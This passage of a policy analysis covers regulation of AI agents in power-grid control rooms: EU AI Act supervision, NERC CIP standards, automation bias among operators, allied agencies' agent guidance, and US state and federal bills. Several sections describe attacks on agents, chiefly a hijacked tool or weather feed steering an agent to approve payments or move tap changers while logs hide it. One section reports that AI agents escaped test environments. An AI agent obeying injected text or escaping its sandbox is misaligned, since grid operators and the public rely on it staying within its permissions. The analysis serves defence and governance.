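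If the assistant's developer forbade high-risk uses, a TSO that became the provider anyway could not claim help from that developer under Article 25(2). It could still ask for the documentation that Article 53 requires the model's developer to give to companies building on the model.

### Agreements with the model's supplier

Article 25(4) requires written agreements with suppliers. It exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, even those published under an open licence. A utility that wants no outside connection can download such a model and run it on its own servers, as EPRI proposes. But a TSO that built version C on one would need a written agreement with a publisher that may not know of the TSO, and the Act does not explain how that should work.

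The developer of a language model may be easier to fine for breaching this duty than the vendor of a bare voltage model, because the Act defines the developer of a general-purpose model as a provider.

A good agreement would also cover remote updates, either by fixing the model's version or by giving the provider time to repeat its tests before each replacement. A large developer may refuse to give a single grid company these terms, which is a reason to prefer a downloaded model that changes only when the TSO replaces it.

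### Who supervises the agent?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, also gives the office exclusive responsibility for many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. The amendment excludes safety components in critical infrastructure from this arrangement because national authorities already supervise the sector.

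| What needs supervising | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| The general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A high-risk grid agent | National market surveillance authority |
| A grid agent that is not a safety component, from the model's own developer | AI Office |
| The same agent, from an unrelated company | National market surveillance authority |
| The TSO's use of the agent | National market surveillance authority |

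The division is sensible for version C, since a national authority is more likely to understand tap changers. But who supervises now depends on the classification, which is often debatable for versions A and B. If a model developer sold a warning agent and declared that it was not a safety component, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority that disagreed could claim the case or ask the AI Office to act, which would have up to four months to say whether it will.

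A national authority investigating a high-risk agent may also need information that only the model's developer has. If its own efforts to get that information fail, Article 75(3) lets the authority ask the AI Office to enforce access. The amendment adds a category for agentic AI to the list of specialisms for outside assessors, but providers of infrastructure systems still assess those systems themselves.

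### Agents under the CIP standards

Whether the CIP standards apply to an agent depends first on whether it could harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 post on Energy Central, the blogger Tom Alrich argues that a language model that only advises an authorised person has no such effect, so the standards do not apply to it. He opposes letting agents control or monitor the grid, arguing that nobody can fully audit a language model or permanently fix its faults. He also objects to changing CIP-004, the standard on staff background checks and training, so that agents could count as cleared employees.

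Alrich's reading of the 15-minute test is convenient for utilities but open to challenge, for the same reasons that version B probably meets the test. He concedes that there is a cybersecurity problem if people blindly follow the model, but he treats that as a failing of the people.

An agent's status can also change without any new software. An advisory agent meets the 15-minute test as soon as the utility gives it permission to use a tool that sends tap commands. A utility that tracks installed programs and open ports might not record the new permission as a change.

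Remote access raises a similar problem. CIP-005 requires multi-factor authentication for interactive remote access, which NERC defines as access that a person starts. If an agent outside the protected network queries the EMS by itself, its queries could count as communication between systems, which the definition excludes. At its more important sites, the utility must still be able to detect and disable vendors' remote sessions, including automated ones, so it could cut off a vendor's agent there, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

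Sources disagree on whether the CIP standards allow cloud hosting. According to NLR, they currently allow no cloud service, so utilities must run models on their own premises. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* shows an eGridGPT alarm tool running on premises. Khuhro reports that another national laboratory, PNNL, has pointed to demonstrated ways of building compliant cloud applications for control rooms, though OATI itself runs its agents only in its own data centres. The standards do not explicitly ban cloud services, but they require proof of controls over particular devices, and customers of a shared data centre can rarely obtain that proof. A cloud tool is much easier to justify if the utility can show that the tool is not a BES Cyber System. NERC's planned 100-series could widen the options.

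### When operators approve nearly everything

Much of this law assumes that an agent's advice is safer than its actions because a person must act on the advice before it affects the grid. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude an outage-warning tool partly because it cannot act by itself. Alrich's reading of the CIP standards also depends on the distinction between advice and action, as does *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a working group of control-system suppliers. The briefing would prohibit generative AI from autonomously controlling systems whose failure has severe consequences, but could allow its use where a human "command broker" makes the final decision.

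The briefing bases this line on predictability, since a language model can respond differently to the same input, whereas other machine learning can be deterministic. But the voltage model in version C, which always gives the same output for the same input, can still fail under attack, and the same input will then cause the same failure each time.

How much protection the person provides depends on how often they reject bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises evidence of automation bias in aviation and monitoring tasks, where people overlooked problems that the automated system did not flag and acted on its wrong advice. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort. Control room operators have the same incentive if they can accept a proposal with one click but must work out an alternative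 to reject it.

There is also evidence that trained people are less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. In studies where experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong AI advice on an identification task than the general public, after adjusting for factors such as age and trust in AI.

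Grid operators are trained professionals, so they probably behave more like the cadets and experts than like the online workers. Operators can also distrust a tool, as Swissgrid's operators did when they hardly used the recommendations they were given. But FirstEnergy's operators were professionals too, and in 2003 they trusted an alarm system that had stopped working. The experiments do not show how operators behave after months with an agent that is almost always right.

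An agent with a high approval rate can still make harmful proposals. If it makes 40 proposals a day, or 14,600 a year, and one in 500 is harmful, it makes about 29 harmful proposals a year.

| | Careful operators | Inattentive operators |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals they reject | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful proposals that reach the grid each year | 3 | 26 |
| Share of all proposals they approve | 99.8% | 99.98% |

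Both groups approve nearly every proposal because nearly all of them deserve approval, so a supervisor reading the log would struggle to tell the groups apart. The TSO could distinguish them by planting harmful proposals in a training simulator. If operators rejected all 60 independent planted proposals, their true rate of accepting such proposals would be below about 5 per cent by the 3/n rule, at least in the simulator.

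*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls Article 14's recognition of automation bias vague. A warning in the manual might be enough to comply, and the law does not require anyone to measure whether operators still reject bad advice.

The time savings from agents make this more urgent, because the agents would save little time if the California ISO's reviewers repeated every check. When asked how to test for events that a model misses, the experts on Khuhro's panel recommended comparing the model with conventional methods and using a human reviewer as a further safeguard. But a reviewer who has just read a report that lists no problems may be less likely to look for what it omits.

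Tool design can help. TenneT's GridOptions gives operators several plans to compare, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classifies it as leaving them in full control. An operator can still pick the first plan without considering the others, but comparing several plans takes more thought than approving one.

### Government guidance on agents

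The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies and published in May 2026. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. A strict reading would exclude version C and probably version B, and the California ISO's outage reviews may not count as low-risk either. The advice is not binding, and the agencies also explain how to control agents in high-stakes work, so they evidently expect some organisations to go further.

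In one of the agencies' examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with wide access to financial systems. The attacker inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments, while the logs show only the trusted agent's activity. In a control room, an attacker could use a weather feed in the same way to send commands to tap changers. The agencies recommend separating the roles of reading and acting, checking permissions at every privileged step and preventing agents from changing logs. The part of the voltage agent that reads outside text should therefore have no access to the tap changers, and a separate program should check each command against fixed limits.

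They also want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions need human approval, so that the agent cannot classify its own request as harmless. They advise organisations to test agents in isolated environments and then give the agents more autonomy in stages. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments, so a TSO should keep its test computers separate from the live grid and secure them as carefully as the control room.

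Until security practices mature, the agencies advise organisations to value reversible actions above efficiency. The operator can usually reverse a single tap step, so it seems to qualify. But when the grid is close to voltage collapse, the same step may cause damage before anyone can reverse it, so the TSO would have to tie the agent's permissions to the state of the grid.

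## What does the record of these rules suggest for governing more capable AI?

The official advice on AI agents is voluntary, as the reliability rules of the North American grid were for almost 40 years. A private body now writes binding grid standards and a public agency approves them. The two have left two decades of dated records, which are useful to governments deciding how to regulate more capable AI.

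### From voluntary to mandatory standards

Utilities founded NERC after the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. NERC wrote rules for its members but could not fine companies that broke them. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarms failed unnoticed. The task force that investigated the blackout found that companies had broken several NERC rules and recommended making the rules mandatory.

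Congress did so in August 2005. FERC issued an implementing order in February 2006, then certified NERC, and approved the first eight CIP standards in January 2008 (FERC, 2026). Binding cybersecurity rules therefore came about four and a half years after the blackout.

Congress was probably able to act within two years because NERC had already written the rules and companies had used them for decades. The rules lacked enforcement. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes the result as a novel mix of industry self-regulation, technical expertise and significant federal oversight.

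### Did the CIP standards improve security?

Nobody has measured well whether the NERC CIP standards made the grid more secure. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability*, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, raises the question of whether any data support the belief that they did. Ladendorff (2014), in *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability*, studied the opinions of security professionals in the energy industry and warned that a company can comply with the standards and still be unable to withstand an attack. Good data are hard to get because successful attacks on the North American grid are rare and there is no similar grid without the standards to compare it with.

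The most detailed evidence comes from *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 22 US professionals who had applied, audited or written the standards. All 22 said that the standards give the sector a security baseline. Because they work with the standards for a living, they have reasons both to defend the rules and to complain about the workload.

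They complained mostly about audits. Sixteen said some utilities take people away from operations and maintenance to gather evidence, and ten thought the effort exceeded its security value. One consultant knew a company that had spent about 2,000 hours collecting evidence. In its notice, FERC estimates that paperwork for all the CIP standards takes about 833,000 hours a year and costs $64 million, not counting security equipment. That is very little money for an industry worth nearly $500 billion, but the hours matter more because they come partly from the few people who understand both computers and power systems.

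Fourteen interviewees described a zero-tolerance approach, in which a single missed patch counts as a violation. One said a company that gets 99.9 per cent of its patches right is still non-compliant. That approach cannot work for a learned model's outputs, because every such model makes some errors. A standard for the voltage model would have to set an acceptable error rate and a number of trials, and auditors would have to accept statistical evidence.

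The interviews also show how a precise rule can become outdated. CIP-007 requires passwords to have at least eight characters of at least three types and to be changed regularly. Security experts now prefer long, simple passphrases, which one interviewee said the rule does not allow. A fixed attack test for learned models could have the same problem. If a standard had required testing against only the weaker of Chung and Zhang's two attacks, a controller could have passed and still failed against the stronger one.

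Seventeen interviewees considered fines essential, and twelve thought existing fines did not deter enough. In 2019 NERC fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 security violations, according to Tenable's *Three Key Ways to Ensure NERC Compliance*. That is about $79,000 per violation, far below the legal maximum of more than $1 million per violation per day. One interviewee said the fine still got the industry's attention.

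Fines may also make companies less open. Eight of the 22 interviewees said utilities hesitate to report incidents because they do not trust the agencies or do not know what will happen if they do. All 22 said the standards do not make clear which incidents a company must report. US aviation handles this by having NASA, which does not issue fines, collect confidential reports of near misses. A similar arrangement would suit AI, since a utility or developer that sees a model behave strangely will often not know whether it has broken a rule.

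Some evidence suggests companies do not go far beyond what the rules require. The CIP standards long required utilities to watch traffic at the edge of their protected networks but not inside them. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) reports that only 46 per cent of the industrial networks the company assessed had adequate monitoring. Dragos sells monitoring software, and the figure may include other industries. Still, if companies neglect a well-known security measure until a standard requires it, few utilities are likely to test their models on altered readings voluntarily.

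### How long a new standard takes

Two recent cases show how slowly the rules change. One adapted the standards to virtual machines, and the other required utilities to monitor traffic inside their networks.

| Step | Virtual machines | Monitoring inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2016, as a NERC project | 19 January 2023, when FERC ordered a standard |
| NERC submits its text | 10 July 2024 | 24 June 2024 |
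| FERC approves | 19 March 2026 | Published on 2 July 2025 |
| First duties bind | 1 July 2028 | 1 October 2028 |
| All duties bind | 1 July 2028 | 1 October 2031 |

The virtualisation rules will become binding on 1 July 2028, 12 years after the project began. The last two years come from NERC's plan, which gives companies 24 months from the date FERC's order took effect, 26 May 2026, plus the time until the next calendar quarter starts.

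The monitoring rule was faster because FERC had set a deadline, but its first duties still take effect 68 months after FERC ordered it. NERC took 17 months to write the rule, FERC took about 12 months to review it, and companies have about 39 months to prepare. FERC issued the order seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A utility that retrains its voltage model every three months would put 22 new versions into service between the order and the first duties.

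More than half of the 68 months is preparation time, so faster drafting alone would not help much. Utilities need that time to buy and install sensors, sometimes during planned outages. A rule requiring them to test a model on altered readings would need no new substation equipment and could take effect much sooner.

FERC also found, in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), that NERC's draft left out the systems outside the protected network that control who may enter it. FERC cannot rewrite a standard, so it approved the incomplete version and gave NERC 12 months to extend it. FERC approved the extended version in August 2026, and utilities must meet the last of its requirements in October 2031. The Kleinman Center's *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (2024) recommends that Congress let FERC modify proposed standards itself.

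According to Dragos, a group it calls VOLTZITE already has lasting access to American electricity and telecommunications networks and collects data on the grid's layout, which attackers need for false data injection.

The system can move faster when the need is urgent, as it has with data centres. In April 2026 NERC published draft criteria that would require data centres and cryptocurrency mines to register with it, according to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*. In July FERC ordered NERC to submit the registration rules and reliability standards for these loads by the end of the year. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) notes that neither the rules nor the standards can be enforced until NERC and FERC have completed their procedures.

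AI companies that run large data centres may therefore end up on NERC's register because of their electricity use rather than what their models do. IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* proposes giving AI data centres faster grid connections in return for meeting security standards.

Writing standards quickly also has drawbacks. Eight of the interviewees noted that NERC had written the monitoring standard in about a year, and one of them, who has helped draft standards, doubted that people understood how heavily it would affect utilities.

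### What the design of the rules teaches

Size thresholds leave out many small facilities that matter together. FERC counts 1,579 companies under CIP-003, the standard that also covers low-impact systems, but only about 400 under most of the other standards, so about three quarters probably have only low-impact systems. A 1,500-megawatt power plant is classed as medium impact, while thirty 50-megawatt solar parks owned by different companies are all low impact, even if they use the same vendor's model. As small plants replace large ones, more of the grid falls into the lowest class.

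Dragos describes an attack on European wind and solar plants in December 2025 as the first coordinated one on such facilities at scale. FERC has responded by raising the minimum security requirements. In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved a new version of CIP-003 that requires owners of low-impact systems to authenticate remote users, protect their login data in transit and detect malicious traffic. The cost is modest, at about $34,000 for each of 406 small companies by FERC's estimate. Two individuals objected that the standard requires companies to detect attacks but not to respond promptly. FERC left response times to NERC's later work.

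AI rules based on a size threshold have the same weakness. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for general-purpose models does not measure how many control rooms use a model or what equipment it can switch. A small model that 200 utilities connect to their tap changers could endanger the grid more than a much larger one they use only for correspondence, so a regulator would also need to count shared suppliers and connections to grid equipment.

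Rules for organisations adapt well to new technology, as when NIS2 covered the voltage model without mentioning it. But companies must work out for themselves what to do. Seventeen of the interviewees said that newer CIP standards set outcomes instead of methods, and fourteen said that this made things harder for utilities. CIP-013, for example, requires a plan for supplier risks but specifies little about its contents, and many utilities struggled to write one. Seven interviewees said that large utilities like this freedom while small ones need step-by-step instructions.

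For learned models, a regulator could combine the two approaches. The binding rule would state the goal, such as preventing an attacker with a given level of access from pushing a voltage out of range. A separate document would describe a default test, which small utilities could follow and large ones could replace with something at least as strict. The regulator could then update the test without a new vote on the rule, which would avoid the password problem.

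The AI Act, which regulates products, is the only one of the four bodies of law that names data poisoning and adversarial examples. It relies on technical standards to set how much resistance to these attacks is enough, and those standards are late. In the North American system, by contrast, utilities have no duty until NERC has finished the text of a standard. The EU's approach of imposing a general duty from a fixed date and adding the details later is probably better for a new risk, because authorities can enforce the duty against an obviously careless company in the meantime. But it works only if the law provides a fallback until the standards are ready, such as the outside assessment that the AI Act requires for some biometric systems but not for grid models.

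### Proposals to copy the model for frontier AI

In CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* (2024), policy adviser Christopher Covino argued that Congress should set up a similar system for companies that develop AI. US policy was then heading towards duties for the banks and hospitals that use AI, which he compared to regulating drivers but not carmakers. He considered a conventional regulator politically unrealistic in Washington, since industry opposition had already weakened a California bill. He thought an industry body under federal oversight might win Republican support, because Republicans had sponsored a similar plan for the cybersecurity of water utilities. He suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could grow into that body.

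His comparison with cars fits the grid less well than he suggests. The CIP standards bind the utilities and not the companies that sell them software, so in his comparison NERC regulates the drivers. A copy of NERC for AI would have to bind the developers instead. That would help with version C only if it also covered developers of small, specialised models.

By 2026 the debate had turned to another regulatory model, FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and government might soon agree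 on such a body, and argued that early design choices would decide whether it worked.

Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much government should do. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the White House controls. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, draws the opposite lesson from finance. He accepts a narrow role for industry bodies, but not in place of public oversight.

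The grid's record supports Steele on one point. NERC's standards became enforceable only when Congress gave a federal agency power over them, and FERC ordered the monitoring rule that utilities had not adopted on their own. The record also gives Gadinis some support, because 16 of the 22 interviewees said that some auditors did not understand control systems, which shows how much depends on expertise.

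A private regulator also raises a constitutional question. *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, presents legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that the government lacks the capacity to detect the risks of advanced models or judge developers' safeguards. That is a reason to delegate the work, but US courts expect a public agency to keep control of a private rule-maker. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a horse racing law partly because the supervising agency could not change the private body's rules, and Congress then gave the agency that power. FERC still lacks that power over the grid's private rule-maker, so a law for AI should not copy that part of the grid model.

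### Why AI developers are not grid operators

Grid standards build on physics that engineers agree about, so a utility can check whether a voltage is within its range and simulate the loss of each line. Regulators have no equation for predicting whether a language model will follow a harmful instruction hidden in a maintenance request. This is a strong reason not to expect AI standards to be as precise as those for voltage. It is a weaker objection to using the CIP standards as a model, because they also deal with attackers who adapt. After 18 years, nobody can show how many attacks the CIP standards have prevented, which suggests that the effects of AI standards may also be hard to measure.

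The developers of the most capable AI models are easy to identify, as grid operators are. FERC's notice counts about 1,500 US companies on NERC's register, and far fewer companies build those models. But NERC's drafts need votes from many kinds of companies, so no single company decides. One interviewee said that small utilities had sent people to drafting teams just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard. If five AI developers wrote their own rules, each would have much more influence than any utility has at NERC.

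Companies that use a model are harder to identify once it has been published. A transmission line has a known owner and a fixed location, but anyone can download a published model, change it and connect it to equipment. Rules for developers would not cover those users, so the law would still need to place duties on a utility that runs a modified open model.

Utilities also have a reason to want each other to follow the rules, because a failure at one can black out its neighbours. AI developers mostly don't share risk in this way, and one may even gain customers when a competitor fails. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes creating a shared interest through an insurer that the developers would own together. The insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, and each member would lose money if another caused damage.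 This would work best for accidents that an insurer can price, and less well for a catastrophe larger than its reserves.

Self-regulation may be becoming outdated even for the grid. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that it was good enough in earlier decades, but that NERC is not adapting adequately to a grid with much more wind and solar power. AI is changing faster than the grid, so the best features to copy are FERC's power to order a standard by a fixed date and NERC's regular outside audits. The industry's vote on each proposed standard is the feature most likely to cause delay.

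### What Montana enacted

Some American legislators have written rules specifically for AI that controls infrastructure. As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) included a requirement for "shutdown capabilities" in its title. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the operator of a critical facility would have had to be able to switch off the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. This resembles the stop function that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

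The Montana Legislature removed the requirement before passing the *Right to Compute Act* (2025). Under the act, the company that uses the system must write a reasonable risk management policy, but only after putting the system into service. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. (The act also names "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably meaning ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.) The act requires no test, sets no deadline or penalty, and does not require anyone to check the policy.

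Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) includes substations, control centres and power lines in its definition of a critical facility. It is less clear whether the duty covers the voltage model.

| System | Does the Montana duty apply? |
|---|---|
| Version A, warns | Probably not, because it controls nothing |
| Version B, recommends | Doubtful, because the operator moves the tap changer |
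| Version C, acts | Probably, if moving a tap changer is a "consequential decision" |
| An agent that only gives advice in plain language | No, if its terms of use forbid unlawful content |

The act covers only systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one, but it does not define "consequential decision". It also copies the AI Act's exceptions for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks almost word for word, but omits the EU's duty to document and register their use. A utility may not need a new policy, because a plan it prepared under federal requirements is enough. The act does not say the plan must mention AI, so a utility could try to rely on one it wrote for the CIP standards.

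Most of the act, however, protects the right to own and use computing resources. The state may restrict that right only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act's definition of government actions includes a "test" that restricts the use of such resources. If Montana later required private utilities to test their models by attacking them before use, a company could challenge the requirement under this act. The state would have a good defense, since grid safety is an obvious public interest, but it would have to make that case in court.

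### What the federal bills would add

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, none of which was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

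The SAFE AI Act would probably matter most to a grid operator, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent built on a frontier model wrongly moved tap changers and caused a blackout, a factory that lost a day's production might have a claim against the model's developer. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

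All three proposals concern the most advanced models. A vendor that trains a small neural network on grid data would probably be outside them, even if its customers let the network act as version C. In Montana, the federal CIP standards would remain the main source of binding duties for such a model.
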